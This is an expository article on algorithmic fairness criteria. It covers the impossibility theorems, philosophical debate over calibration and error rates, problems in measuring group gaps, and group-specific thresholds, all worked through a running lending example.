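In 1971 Richard Darlington expressed both definitions in terms of correlations and proved them incompatible unless the test predicts perfectly or the outcome is uncorrelated with the group. By 1976 researchers had also defined equal opportunity (Nancy Cole), predictive parity (Robert Linn, who didn't advocate it) and equalized odds (Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick).

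Work on test fairness then largely stopped. Petersen and Novick had come to think that group parity could justify the discrimination its supporters wanted to correct, and that institutions should instead openly weigh the social value of reducing disadvantage. Cole wrote in 2001 that decades of research had produced no agreed way to tell whether a test was fair. After 2011, machine learning researchers rediscovered most of the earlier findings, including the incompatibility between criteria.

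### Why the rates can't all match

Chouldechova's version of the incompatibility can be proved by counting alone. For a group of n people with base rate p, TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is another name for precision.

1. The group has p × n people with the outcome, and the rule selects TPR × p × n of them.
2. For each of these, the rule also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV people who lack the outcome. That makes TPR × p × n × (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives.
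3. Dividing by the (1 − p) × n people who lack the outcome gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For the lender's group A, the right-hand side is 590/410 × 250/550 × 550/590 = 250/410, or 61.0%. For group B, it is 410/590 × 190/310 × 310/410 = 190/590, or 32.2%. Both match the direct count.

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates must differ by the ratio of their values of p/(1 − p), unless the base rates are equal, the rule selects nobody who lacks the outcome, or it selects nobody who has it. That ratio is 2.07 for the lender and 1.63 for COMPAS. The actual ratio of false positive rates in Broward County was higher, at 1.91, mostly because the true positive rates also differed. Unequal base rates therefore made some imbalance unavoidable, but a different cutoff, or different cutoffs for the two groups,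 would have changed the particular imbalance that ProPublica found.

All this assumes that the recorded base rates are accurate. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the 51.4% figure overstates how often Black defendants reoffend, and the dispute is partly about faulty records.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores, without any threshold. It considers three conditions: calibration within groups, an equal average score across groups for people who have the outcome, and the same for people who lack it. Scores can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. If base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as a score meets all three conditions, but it doesn't distinguish between people.

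McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, found a short proof, which goes like this for the lender:

1. Calibrated scores average out to each group's base rate. The averages are 0.59 and 0.41, so they differ by 0.18.
2. Suppose people who would repay average t in both groups, and people who would default average f in both groups. A's overall average is then 0.59t + 0.41f, and B's is 0.41t + 0.59f. These differ by 0.18 × (t − f).
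3. The two differences are equal only if t − f = 1, which means that everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone who would default scores 0.

The lender's real scores are far from that. Among people who would repay, the average score is 0.68 in group A and 0.54 in group B. Among people who would default, it is 0.46 in A and 0.32 in B.

McNamara's algebra also applies to decisions. Under equalized odds, the gap in selection rates equals (TPR − FPR) times the gap in base rates. A lender that imposed equalized odds would therefore approve the two groups at rates less than 18 points apart. It could also reach demographic parity only if it approved people who would repay at the same rate as people who would not.

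### Ways round the conflict, and their prices

A regulator might accept small gaps between groups instead of exact equality, but Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this helps only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. Suppose the lender keeps its scores calibrated and allows a 2-point gap between the groups in repayers' average scores and another in defaulters'. By the same algebra, repayers in B would have to score at least 0.89 more than defaulters in B, on average. The present difference is 0.23, and no credit model is likely to reach 0.89. But if the base rates were only 2 points apart, the two gaps would average less than 2 points however poor the model was.

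In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) require the scores to be calibrated and the decisions to have equal error rates. Neither impossibility result rules out this combination. Both conditions can be met whenever some decision rule has equal error rates and, in both groups, the people it approves repay at or above the threshold rate while those it refuses repay below it.

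The lender can equalize error rates between groups A and B and still have calibrated scores. Suppose it approves everyone who scores 0.8, plus 38 of the 300 people in A who score 0.5 and 262 of the 300 in B. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 71% and a false positive rate of 29%. The lender can then rewrite the scores so that a single threshold of 0.5 produces these decisions. In A, it pools the 262 refused applicants who scored 0.5 with the 200 who scored 0.2. Of these 462 people, 171 would repay, so each gets a score of 0.37. In B, the same step gives 538 people a score of 0.22. Everyone else keeps their old score, and the new scores are calibrated.

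This makes the lender discard information and move further from predictive parity. It now reports a 37% chance of repayment for 262 people in A whose chance it knows to be 50%, and it selected them at random, leaving out 38 others exactly like them. Borrowers now repay 78% of approved loans in A and 63% in B, which widens the gap from 7 points to 15. Chouldechova's identity still holds, and the inequality has moved to this repayment share, the one quantity that the method does not constrain.

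Reich and Vijaykumar applied their method to COMPAS and removed the racial gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. In a second test, they used survey data to predict whether people would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills, and required equal true positive rates for people with more and less education. With the most accurate scores, the true positive rate was 79.5% for people with more education and 66.1% for people with less. Their method brought both rates to 72.7%, so some creditworthy people with more education lost access to credit, and the lender's losses rose by about 3%.

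Other researchers weaken one of the conditions. Pleiss and colleagues (2017) keep calibration but equalize only one kind of error. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) replace calibration with a looser condition they call Spanning, which can hold alongside equalized odds in nontrivial cases.

**Changing what a decision is worth.** Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, make use of the exception for equal base rates. In their model, people choose whether to comply with a requirement, such as a tax rule, and they know how an algorithm will judge them. Complying costs a person c, and a favourable decision is worth r, which Penn and Patty call the stakes. Complying raises the chance of a favourable decision by TPR − FPR, so a person complies if

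r × (TPR − FPR) ≥ c

The institution first randomizes some decisions so that both groups face the same error rates. It then adjusts r for each group until the same share of each group complies. Base rates and error rates are then equal across the groups, so precision is too, by Chouldechova's identity.

In their first example, costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, centred on 0 in one group and on 1 in the other. Without incentives, 50% of the low-cost group and 16% of the high-cost group comply. Setting r at zero for the low-cost group and at 1/(TPR − FPR) for the high-cost group brings both to 50%. The price is that the same favourable decision is worth something to members of one group and nothing to members of the other. (The low-cost group's stakes could be higher, as long as the other group's rise to match.)

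Equal stakes can be enough if the two groups' cost curves cross at a positive cost. If they cross only at a negative cost, the institution would have to punish compliance. In one such example, compliance falls from 50% in one group and 84% in the other to 16% in both, a fairly pure case of levelling down. Penn and Patty present these as possibilities, not recommendations, and they note that the model doesn't fit behaviour that has already happened or that people can't change. The model fits lending only in part. Better terms for B might persuade some borrowers to put loan payments first, but they won't help someone who has lost their job and can't pay.

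### Coins and rooms

Every way of resolving the conflict gives something up, so the lender still needs to know which criteria matter. Kleinberg and colleagues take their theorem to mean that almost any risk score can reasonably be accused of bias. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, replies that the accusation is reasonable only if fairness requires the criterion that the score violates, and argues that fairness does not require most of the criteria.

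Hedden imagines giving people coins at random, each labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and then sending each person at random to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on each person's label as its score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. Suppose the draw turns out as follows, and the coins land in exact proportion to their labels.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
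| Coins | 12 marked 0.75, 8 marked 0.125 | 10 marked 0.6, 10 marked 0.4 |
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate (heads predicted) | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

Hedden tests the algorithm against eleven criteria, and it satisfies only calibration within groups. It violates demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. Yet nobody in either room has grounds for complaint, because the algorithm doesn't use room membership, uses the one relevant fact about each person, and predicts as well as anything could. If the algorithm is fair, then fairness doesn't require the criteria it violates.

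Hedden's conclusion concerns only whether a prediction is unfair to people because of their group. He explicitly leaves room for fixing injustice elsewhere, including by setting different thresholds for different groups. A violated criterion may also be evidence of some other unfairness. The coin example doesn't show that fairness requires calibration. Hedden argues for that separately, on the grounds that without calibration the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups. Calibration can also require a model to use group membership, as it did for the lending platform whose blind model misjudged women's risk, and in such cases Hedden would be inclined to give up blindness.

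### Error rates and the spread of risk

A classifier tends to make more errors on a group whose members are all near the decision threshold than on a group whose members are mostly far from it. A group's base rate doesn't determine how many of its members are near the threshold, so two groups with the same base rate can have different error rates.

This effect can be large. Suppose the lender's group B still had a base rate of 41%, but 650 of its members scored 0.2, 350 scored 0.8 and nobody scored 0.5. With the same threshold, B's false positive rate would drop from 32.2% to 11.9% and its true positive rate from 75.6% to 68.3%, even though the lender would treat people with any given score exactly as before.

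Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Ian Ayres described it in 2002, and Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel brought it into the debate on algorithms in 2018. In their view, groups should be compared at the margin, so the least creditworthy person the lender approves should be equally creditworthy in both groups. The lender in the example meets this standard because that person's score is 0.5 in each group. In a 2021 article arguing against equal false positive rates, the philosopher Robert Long similarly attributes the unfairness to miscalibration, because miscalibrated scores have the same effect as applying the wrong threshold to some people. In the abstract of a talk titled *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Goel adds that forcing error rates to match can harm the groups it was meant to protect.

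According to the same abstract, calibration guarantees little. Suppose the lender stopped reading the files of applicants in B and gave all of them a score of 0.41. The scores would be perfectly calibrated, since 410 of the 1,000 would repay, but all of them would fall below the threshold. B's true positive rate would be zero, while A's would still be 93.2%. Hedden agrees that calibration isn't sufficient for fairness, but comparing error rates would reveal this treatment of B, and checking calibration would not.

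### Which premise the critics reject

Most critics accept that the coin algorithm is fair. They disagree about what follows for lenders and courts.

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone (2023) deny that the quality of information about each group must be taken as given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its maker could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. The coin algorithm passes this test because nobody can improve on a coin's true label, but the lender that stopped reading B's files fails. This reply seems the most useful in practice, because one can investigate whether the maker could have reduced an error-rate gap. If rent records or bank statements could cheaply identify some of the creditworthy people in B whom the lender refuses, the lender is partly responsible for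 the spread of B's scores.

Eleonora Viganò and three co-authors reject the analogy between coins and people. Hertweck (2023) summarizes their joint paper's argument in *People are not coins*. A coin's label is a fact about that particular coin, whereas a credit model's prediction about an applicant is based on what happened to other, similar people. Viganò and her co-authors consider these morally different kinds of prediction, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for loans. The difference is real, but Hedden has a version of the example that partly avoids it, in which real people are assigned to rooms at random and a perfectly calibrated model predicts whether they will reoffend. Error rates can differ between the rooms, but it is still hard to see how the model wrongs anyone because of their room.

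The rooms in both of Hedden's cases have no social significance. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari hold that people who are alike in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, regardless of traits that are socially salient and morally arbitrary. A room assigned by lot isn't socially salient, so the coins are no counterexample to their principle. Loi and his coauthors deny the premise that a genuine criterion has to hold for every way of dividing people up. David Gray Grant (2023) defends a revised version of equalized odds as a requirement of procedural fairness. The coins wouldn't refute a revision that compares people's chances before the draw, when everyone faces the same risk of a wrong prediction. Race and family background aren't assigned by lot, so under such a criterion, unequal error rates in lending could still be unfair.

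Deborah Hellman (2020), writing before Hedden, rejects the separation of prediction from use. She argues that calibration bears on what a judge should *believe* about a defendant, while fairness concerns what the judge does. She looks instead at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which may show how heavily a decision-maker weighs each mistake. In the COMPAS data, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King (2025) also treat the balance between the two kinds of error as a sign of whether the decision-maker cares equally about each group.

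Unequal ratios of this kind don't prove that an algorithm is unfair. In Hedden's coin example, the ratio is 3 in Room 1 and 1 in Room 2, although the algorithm weighs mistakes identically in both. But Hellman, Babic and Johnson King claim only that unequal ratios are evidence of unfairness, which Hedden allows. For COMPAS this evidence seems weak, because ProPublica applied one cutoff to everybody and the groups had different base rates.

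Two further replies are objections to the form of the criteria Hedden tested. In *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, Beigang (2023) compares matched members of each group, who are alike in the relevant respects, rather than whole groups. Matched versions of equalized odds and predictive parity can both hold at once. The coin algorithm satisfies them if people are matched by their labels, and the lender satisfies them if applicants are matched by their scores. Much depends on which respects count as relevant, and someone who thinks past exclusion lowered B's scores will not accept the score as one of them.

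Benjamin Eva (2022) argues that Hedden's list is incomplete and proposes "base rate tracking", which requires differences between groups' average scores to match the differences in their base rates. All calibrated scores meet this condition, even those that give everybody in B 0.41, so it is too weak to rule out that lender's scores. It also recreates the original conflict, because McNamara's proof relies on calibration only for what it implies about average scores. The encyclopedia entry also casts doubt on the intuition behind the condition, since many people think it fair that airports screen every passenger alike.

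Calibration is also disputed. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that violating it is discriminatory in only some uses of a prediction. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges the idea that makes calibration appealing, that a calibrated score means the same thing for people in different groups. Everyone belongs to many groups. COMPAS is roughly calibrated by race, but ProPublica found that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A Black woman's high rating is therefore about right for Black defendants on average but too pessimistic for women on average. The statistics don't determine which of these averages gives the meaning of her score.

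Philosophers of probability call this the reference class problem. Calibrating for more groups doesn't remove it, because any imperfect model is miscalibrated for some group, even if that group is just the people it gets wrong. It may well be right that only certain groups matter, such as those that have faced discrimination, but then the argument for calibration rests on the moral importance of those groups rather than on what the score means, and a defender of equal error rates can appeal to the same importance. Hu's argument doesn't favor equal error rates either, since it applies to every attempt to infer fairness to an individual from a group's statistics.

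## Measuring the gaps between groups

The example lender's gaps are calculated from a table that shows whether each applicant would repay and which group they belong to, with many applicants in both groups. Real lenders don't have such a table. They have to decide what counts as repayment, guess at outcomes and group memberships they can't observe, and often work with small groups. Each of these can change the size of a gap, and sometimes its direction, even if the model stays the same.

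### What counts as the outcome

Models predict what the records contain, which is often a stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about. In the best-known example, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) studied software that American hospitals use to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help is meant for people with complex health needs, but the software predicts how much each patient's care will cost.

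The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The difference arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors may explain the lower costs.

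The software didn't use race, and its scores were close to calibrated for cost. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients later had average costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. An auditor who checked calibration against recorded costs would have found little wrong.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a model can only predict, so a better model would probably raise the share by less. When the researchers trained their own models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total cost and 26.7% if it predicted chronic conditions.

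The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758, without any fairness constraint.

The choice of outcome also determines whose claims a criterion protects. If the outcome is cost, equal opportunity protects patients who will be expensive rather than patients who are ill. A lender faces a similar choice. "Repaid" could mean that the borrower eventually paid in full or that no payment was ever late. Suppose people in group B more often have irregular incomes and pay late but in full. Counting these late payers as defaulters would lower B's base rate of repayment and make the lender's refusals look more accurate than they are.

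### Outcomes the lender never sees

The example lender sees repayment only on the loans it makes, so it would know that 550 of its 800 borrowers in A and 310 of its 500 in B repaid. It can calculate selection rates and the share of approved loans repaid, but not true positive rates, because those also depend on how many of the people it refused would have repaid.

If none of them would have, the true positive rate is 100% in both groups. If all of them would have, it is 550/750 = 73.3% in A and 310/810 = 38.3% in B. The gap could therefore range from 61.7 points in A's favour to 26.7 points in B's. In the full table, it is 17.6 points in A's favour. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the trade-off between accuracy and fairness by testing whether any possible set of missing outcomes would place an existing algorithm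 among the best available.

Leaving out the people it refused would mislead the lender. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a gap in true positive rates calculated only from approved applicants is always zero. Everyone in that sample who repaid was approved, so the true positive rate is 100% for every group.

Another option is to fill in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions. Valdrighi and colleagues show how errors in those predictions carry over:

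measured true positive rate = actual rate × (1 − r × e / q)

Here r is the share of the group that the lender refused, e is the predicted repayment rate among those refused minus the actual rate, and q is the share of the whole group that counts as repaying when predictions replace the missing outcomes. Suppose the model predicts that 10% of the refused applicants in B would have repaid, but 20% would have. Then r = 0.5, e = −0.1 and q = 0.36, and B's measured rate is 86.1% instead of 75.6%. If the predictions for A are right, the measured gap shrinks from 17.6 points to 7.1, even though the lender's decisions are the same.

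Statisticians sometimes correct for missing outcomes with a "shadow variable", a feature that predicts the outcome but has no separate influence on whether anyone observes it. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found no usable shadow variable in either of two credit-scoring applications. This is to be expected, because lenders tend to use every feature that predicts repayment.

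The most direct remedy is to approve some applicants at random. If the lender randomly approved 50 of the 500 people it refuses in B, about 10 would repay, which would give it a rough estimate of the repayment rate among the rest. About 40 would default, harming the lender and probably themselves. Demographic parity avoids the problem because it ignores outcomes. That makes it easy to audit, but ease of auditing isn't a reason to think it is the right criterion.

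### Who belongs to which group

Several parties decide which groups to compare. Legislators list the characteristics that lenders may not discriminate on, census officials often supply the categories, and whoever runs the audit decides the remaining cases, which someone else could reasonably decide differently. For example, Obermeyer and colleagues classified people as Black if they identified as Black, even if they also identified with another race, and as White only if they reported no other race or ethnicity.

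Many organizations don't know their users' groups at all. LinkedIn, the professional networking site, has self-reported race for only about 6% of its American members, according to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. Those members chose to answer, so they may not resemble the rest. The company therefore estimates race from surnames and locations, using six categories and census tables. The method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, works as follows:

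P(group | surname, place) = P(group | surname) × P(place | group) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

Suppose that half the people with a certain surname belong to A and half to B, and that 1% of all members of A and 3% of all members of B live in a certain neighbourhood. Someone with that surname who lives there has a 75% chance of belonging to B, since 0.5 × 3 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) = 0.75.

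The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated within each group, which fails when relatives live near each other. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race to test a version that also uses first names. Assigning each voter to their most likely group labelled 32% of Black voters (140,072 of 433,825) as White. It was least accurate for the mixed category "Others", labelling only 13% correctly.

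Random errors in group labels would make gaps look smaller. Suppose the example lender mislabelled a random 20% of each group. The people labelled A would have a selection rate of 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%, and those labelled B a rate of 56%. The 30-point gap would appear to be 18 points.

Real errors in inferred race aren't random, and can make gaps look larger or smaller. Xin and colleagues found that Black voters faced average car insurance premiums $2.66 a month higher than White voters by self-reported race, but $3.42 higher by inferred race. For Hispanic voters, the gap fell from $3.55 to $3.32. One likely reason is that the method tends to assign people to whichever group dominates their neighbourhood, and premiums vary by neighbourhood too. Errors tied to addresses matter unusually much in this dataset, because its premiums varied only with postcode, age and gender. But *STRATA*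 (2025), a paper on another way to infer race, cites a finding by Greenwald and colleagues that these errors also biased measured approval gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) proposes using the probabilities directly, counting the person in the example above as three quarters of a member of B and one quarter of a member of A. LinkedIn's system does this. The method works if, among people with the same surname and neighbourhood, group membership is unrelated to the decision. If members of B are refused more often than members of A with the same surname and neighbourhood, the weighted estimate understates the gap.

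**Correcting a model with the wrong labels.** Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied what happens when someone designs an equalized odds correction using faulty group labels and then applies it using the true ones. They prove that the correction can't widen either error-rate gap under two conditions:

1. Among people with the same outcome and true group, mislabelling is unrelated to the original model's decision.
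2. For each outcome, the two groups' mislabelling rates add up to no more than 100%, and neither is 100% by itself.

If 20% of each group is mislabelled at random, the lender meets both conditions. It would measure true positive rates of 90.6% and 80.3%, a gap of 10.3 points instead of 17.6, so its correction would be too weak but would still help. If either condition fails, the correction can leave the model less fair than before.

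The second condition is easy to meet, but the first is doubtful when the labels come from addresses, because people in poorer neighbourhoods may be both easier to assign to B and more likely to be refused. The proof also assumes that the lender knows each applicant's true group when it decides, but American lenders outside the mortgage market generally don't know this.

### Fair to each group but not to their combinations

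Checking one characteristic at a time can miss large gaps. Suppose that half the applicants in each group are women, and that the lender makes the same 1,300 loans as before but at these rates:

| | Men | Women | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 80% | 50% | 65% |
| Group B | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| All | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The lender satisfies demographic parity between A and B, and between men and women. Yet it approves women in A and men in B at a rate 30 percentage points lower than everyone else. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru documented a well-known but less extreme real case in *Gender Shades* (2018). They found that commercial software for classifying faces by gender was less accurate for women than for men, and less accurate for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned people. It was least accurate for darker-skinned women, so checking either characteristic alone would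 have understated the problem.

The number of groups to check grows quickly when attributes are combined. Five racial categories, two genders and four age bands make 40 groups, so 2,000 applicants would leave an average of 50 in each. Michael Kearns and colleagues (2018) proposed multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the population. Women in A have a selection rate 20 points below that of all other applicants combined and make up a quarter of the total, so their gap counts as 5 points. The same gap for a group that made up 1% of applicants would count as 0.2 points. Critics object that this protects small groups least, as Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) note in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*.

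### Sampling error

A gap measured on a few applicants may reflect chance. If p is the measured selection rate in each group and n is the number of people, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap is

(p_A − p_B) ± 1.96 × √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

The procedure produces an interval containing the true gap about 95% of the time. Here are the results if A has 1,000 applicants and a selection rate of 80%:

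| Applicants in B | B's selection rate | Measured gap | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 50% | 30 points | 26.0 to 34.0 |
| 30 | 50% | 30 points | 11.9 to 48.1 |
| 1,000 | 70% | 10 points | 6.2 to 13.8 |
| 30 | 70% | 10 points | −6.6 to 26.6 |

Among only 30 people, a 30-point gap is large enough to detect, though its size remains very uncertain, while a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance.

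Auditors commonly ignore this and compare the measured gap with a fixed limit, such as 10 points. In a 2026 thesis, Ferrara argues for statistical tests instead, using a method from a paper with colleagues. The method compares each group with everyone else and reports a violation if the interval for the gap excludes zero. For large groups, it uses an interval equivalent to the one above.

That formula is unreliable for very small groups. If all 10 members of a group are approved, p(1 − p) is zero, which wrongly implies that the group's rate is known exactly. The method switches to a Bayesian test whenever fewer than 30 people are approved or fewer than 30 are refused, either in the group or among everyone else. The test starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible, updates on the counts, draws many pairs of rates, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting gaps. For 15 approvals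 among 30 people in B, it gives roughly 13 to 47 points, close to the simpler formula's result.

Ferrara and colleagues tried this on COMPAS and on census income data, splitting each dataset at random 20 times. A fixed limit of 10 points flagged some small groups whose gaps could have been due to chance and missed a smaller but statistically clear gap in a large group. One small group's gap exceeded the limit in about half of the splits.

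Some groups are too small for the test to detect any gap. If a model refuses 90% of all applicants, the test can't detect a disadvantage to a group with fewer than 35 members, even if the model refuses all of them. Failing to detect a gap therefore doesn't show that there is none. If B had 30 applicants and the same 80% selection rate as A, the interval would still run from −14.5 to 14.5 points. To show that the gap is acceptably small, the lender would need the whole interval to lie within a tolerance it had chosen in advance. If both selection rates were 80%, 1,000 applicants in each group would be enough for a tolerance of 5 points, since the interval would run from −3.5 to 3.5 points.

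A significance test can't replace a tolerance. With a million applicants in each group, a test would flag a gap of 0.2 percentage points as a violation, though few people would think it mattered. A lender that tested 40 groups at the 5% level should also expect about two false alarms even if no gaps existed.

Excluding small groups removes the noise and can change the measured gap substantially. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) found that the largest error-rate gap between any two racial groups in COMPAS data was 1.000, the maximum possible. The test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Excluding groups of fewer than 30 people reduced the gap to 0.296 and sometimes reversed whether a correction seemed to help. But leaving people out of an audit because their group is small is hard to defend as fair. Collecting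 several years of decisions, or reporting the wide interval, at least keeps them in the audit.

### Differences and ratios

The lender's selection rates of 50% and 80% can be reported as a gap of 30 percentage points or a ratio of 0.625. The two measures can rank lenders differently, and the ratio depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals.

| Selection rates, B and A | Difference | Ratio of approvals, B to A | Ratio of refusals, B to A |
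| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 80% | 30 points | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| 5% and 8% | 3 points | 0.625 | 1.03 |
| 95% and 98% | 3 points | 0.97 | 2.5 |

The difference shows how many people a gap affects. If B's 1,000 applicants were approved at A's rate, 300 more of them would get a loan in the first row, and 30 more in each of the other rows. A ratio shows how the groups' chances compare. The ratio of approval rates seems more informative for something scarce, such as a scholarship, and the ratio of refusal rates for something most people get, such as a bank account.

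A limit on the difference between approval rates isn't equivalent to a limit on their ratio. Ferrara and colleagues describe the 80 percent rule (also called the four-fifths rule) as a maximum difference of 0.2. But the rule limits the ratio, so the lender in the second row would fail it with a difference of only 0.03.

Either measure can also improve while everyone is treated worse. Narla adjusted a model that predicted which borrowers on the lending platform Lending Club would default. It originally flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.78 times as often as the richest. After the adjustment, the ratio was 0.97, close to parity, and the largest difference between quarters had fallen from 2.4 percentage points to 1.8. But the share of borrowers flagged had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every quarter, twice the actual default rate. This increase is visible in the four selection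 rates but not in the ratio or the difference. Part of it came from a change in how the thresholds were chosen, separate from the fairness constraint.

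## Setting separate thresholds for each group

The lender can close the gaps it has measured by changing whom it approves at each score, without altering the model. Hardt and colleagues showed how to do this at the lowest cost for equal opportunity and equalized odds.

### From curves to thresholds

The method starts with each group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The lender has only three scores, so its curves have few corners:

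| Lowest score approved | A: false positive rate | A: true positive rate | B: false positive rate | B: true positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody approved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 24.4% | 67.8% | 6.8% | 39.0% |
| 0.5 | 61.0% | 93.2% | 32.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For equalized odds, the lender then takes four steps.

1. **Join the corners.** By choosing at random between two thresholds, the lender can reach any point on the straight line between two corners. If it approves everyone in A who scores 0.8 and flips a fair coin for each person who scores 0.5, it lands halfway between A's two middle corners. With more randomness it can also reach any point below the curve, down to the diagonal, where decisions ignore the score.
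2. **Find the overlap.** Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the lender can use only points on or below both curves. The upper edge of this region follows whichever curve is lower.
3. **Choose the best point.** The lender puts a cost on each kind of mistake and picks the point on the upper edge with the lowest total cost.
4. **Turn the point into a rule.** If a group's curve passes through the chosen point, one threshold is enough. If the curve passes above it, the lender has to make less accurate decisions about that group. It sets two thresholds, approves everyone above the higher one and nobody below the lower one, and approves people in between with a fixed probability.

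Equal opportunity is easier to satisfy because only the true positive rates have to match. If scores are continuous, a single threshold per group can achieve any true positive rate, so the lender needs no randomness. The lender in the example needs some only because hundreds of people share each score, and matching the rates can require approving some people with a given score but not others.

### The same 1,300 loans under four rules

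Suppose the lender keeps making 1,300 loans, so that the rules differ only in who gets them.

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | True positive rates, A and B | False positive rates, A and B | Loans repaid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single threshold | 80.0% | 50.0% | 93.2% and 75.6% | 61.0% and 32.2% | 860 |
| Demographic parity | 65.0% | 65.0% | 80.5% and 82.9% | 42.7% and 52.5% | 815 |
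| Equal opportunity | 66.8% | 63.2% | 82.0% and 82.0% | 44.9% and 50.1% | 820 |
| Equalized odds | 68.0% | 62.0% | 81.5% and 81.5% | 48.5% and 48.5% | 815 |

All three adjusted rules move loans from people in A who score 0.5 to people in B who score 0.2. Each transfer reduces the number of repaid loans by 0.3 on average. Demographic parity requires 150 transfers, which result in 45 fewer repaid loans, and equal opportunity requires 132, which result in about 40 fewer.

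Equalized odds requires only 120 transfers, which lose 36 repayments, but it loses another 9 within group A. The two groups together contain 1,000 people who would repay and 1,000 who would not, so a rule with the same true and false positive rates in both groups makes 1,300 loans when those two rates add up to 130%. The best such point on B's curve has a true positive rate of 81.5% and a false positive rate of 48.5%. A's curve reaches a true positive rate of 84.6% at the same false positive rate, but the lender has to keep A's rate at 81.5% to match B's.

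One way to do that is to approve all 500 people in A who score 0.8, 150 of the 300 who score 0.5, and 30 of the 200 who score 0.2. These 680 loans yield 400 + 75 + 6 = 481 repayments. Moving the 30 loans from people who score 0.2 to people who score 0.5 would raise the total to 490. But A's true positive rate would then be 83.1% and its false positive rate 46.3%, a combination that no rule can achieve in B. Nobody in B gains from the 9 fewer repayments in A, so this part of the loss is levelling down.

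How much these constraints reduce the number of repaid loans depends heavily on how many loans the lender makes. With 1,000 loans, the lender could meet demographic parity by approving the top half of each group, or equalized odds by using the rule that kept its scores calibrated. Either way, borrowers would repay 710 loans, as many as under the best unconstrained rule for 1,000 loans. The constraints greatly reduce repayment only when they lead the lender to approve people who score 0.2.

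The method also works if a vendor supplies yes-or-no decisions without scores, but the lender can then only overturn some approvals or refusals at random. If it received just the single-threshold decisions and still had to make 1,300 loans, the best equalized odds rule would have a true positive rate of 78.6%, and borrowers would repay 786 loans instead of 815.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

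Post-processing is certain to match any other method only if the scores are as accurate as the features allow, so Hardt and colleagues also prove a bound for imperfect scores:

expected loss of the adjusted rule ≤ expected loss of the best equalized odds rule + 2√2 × d

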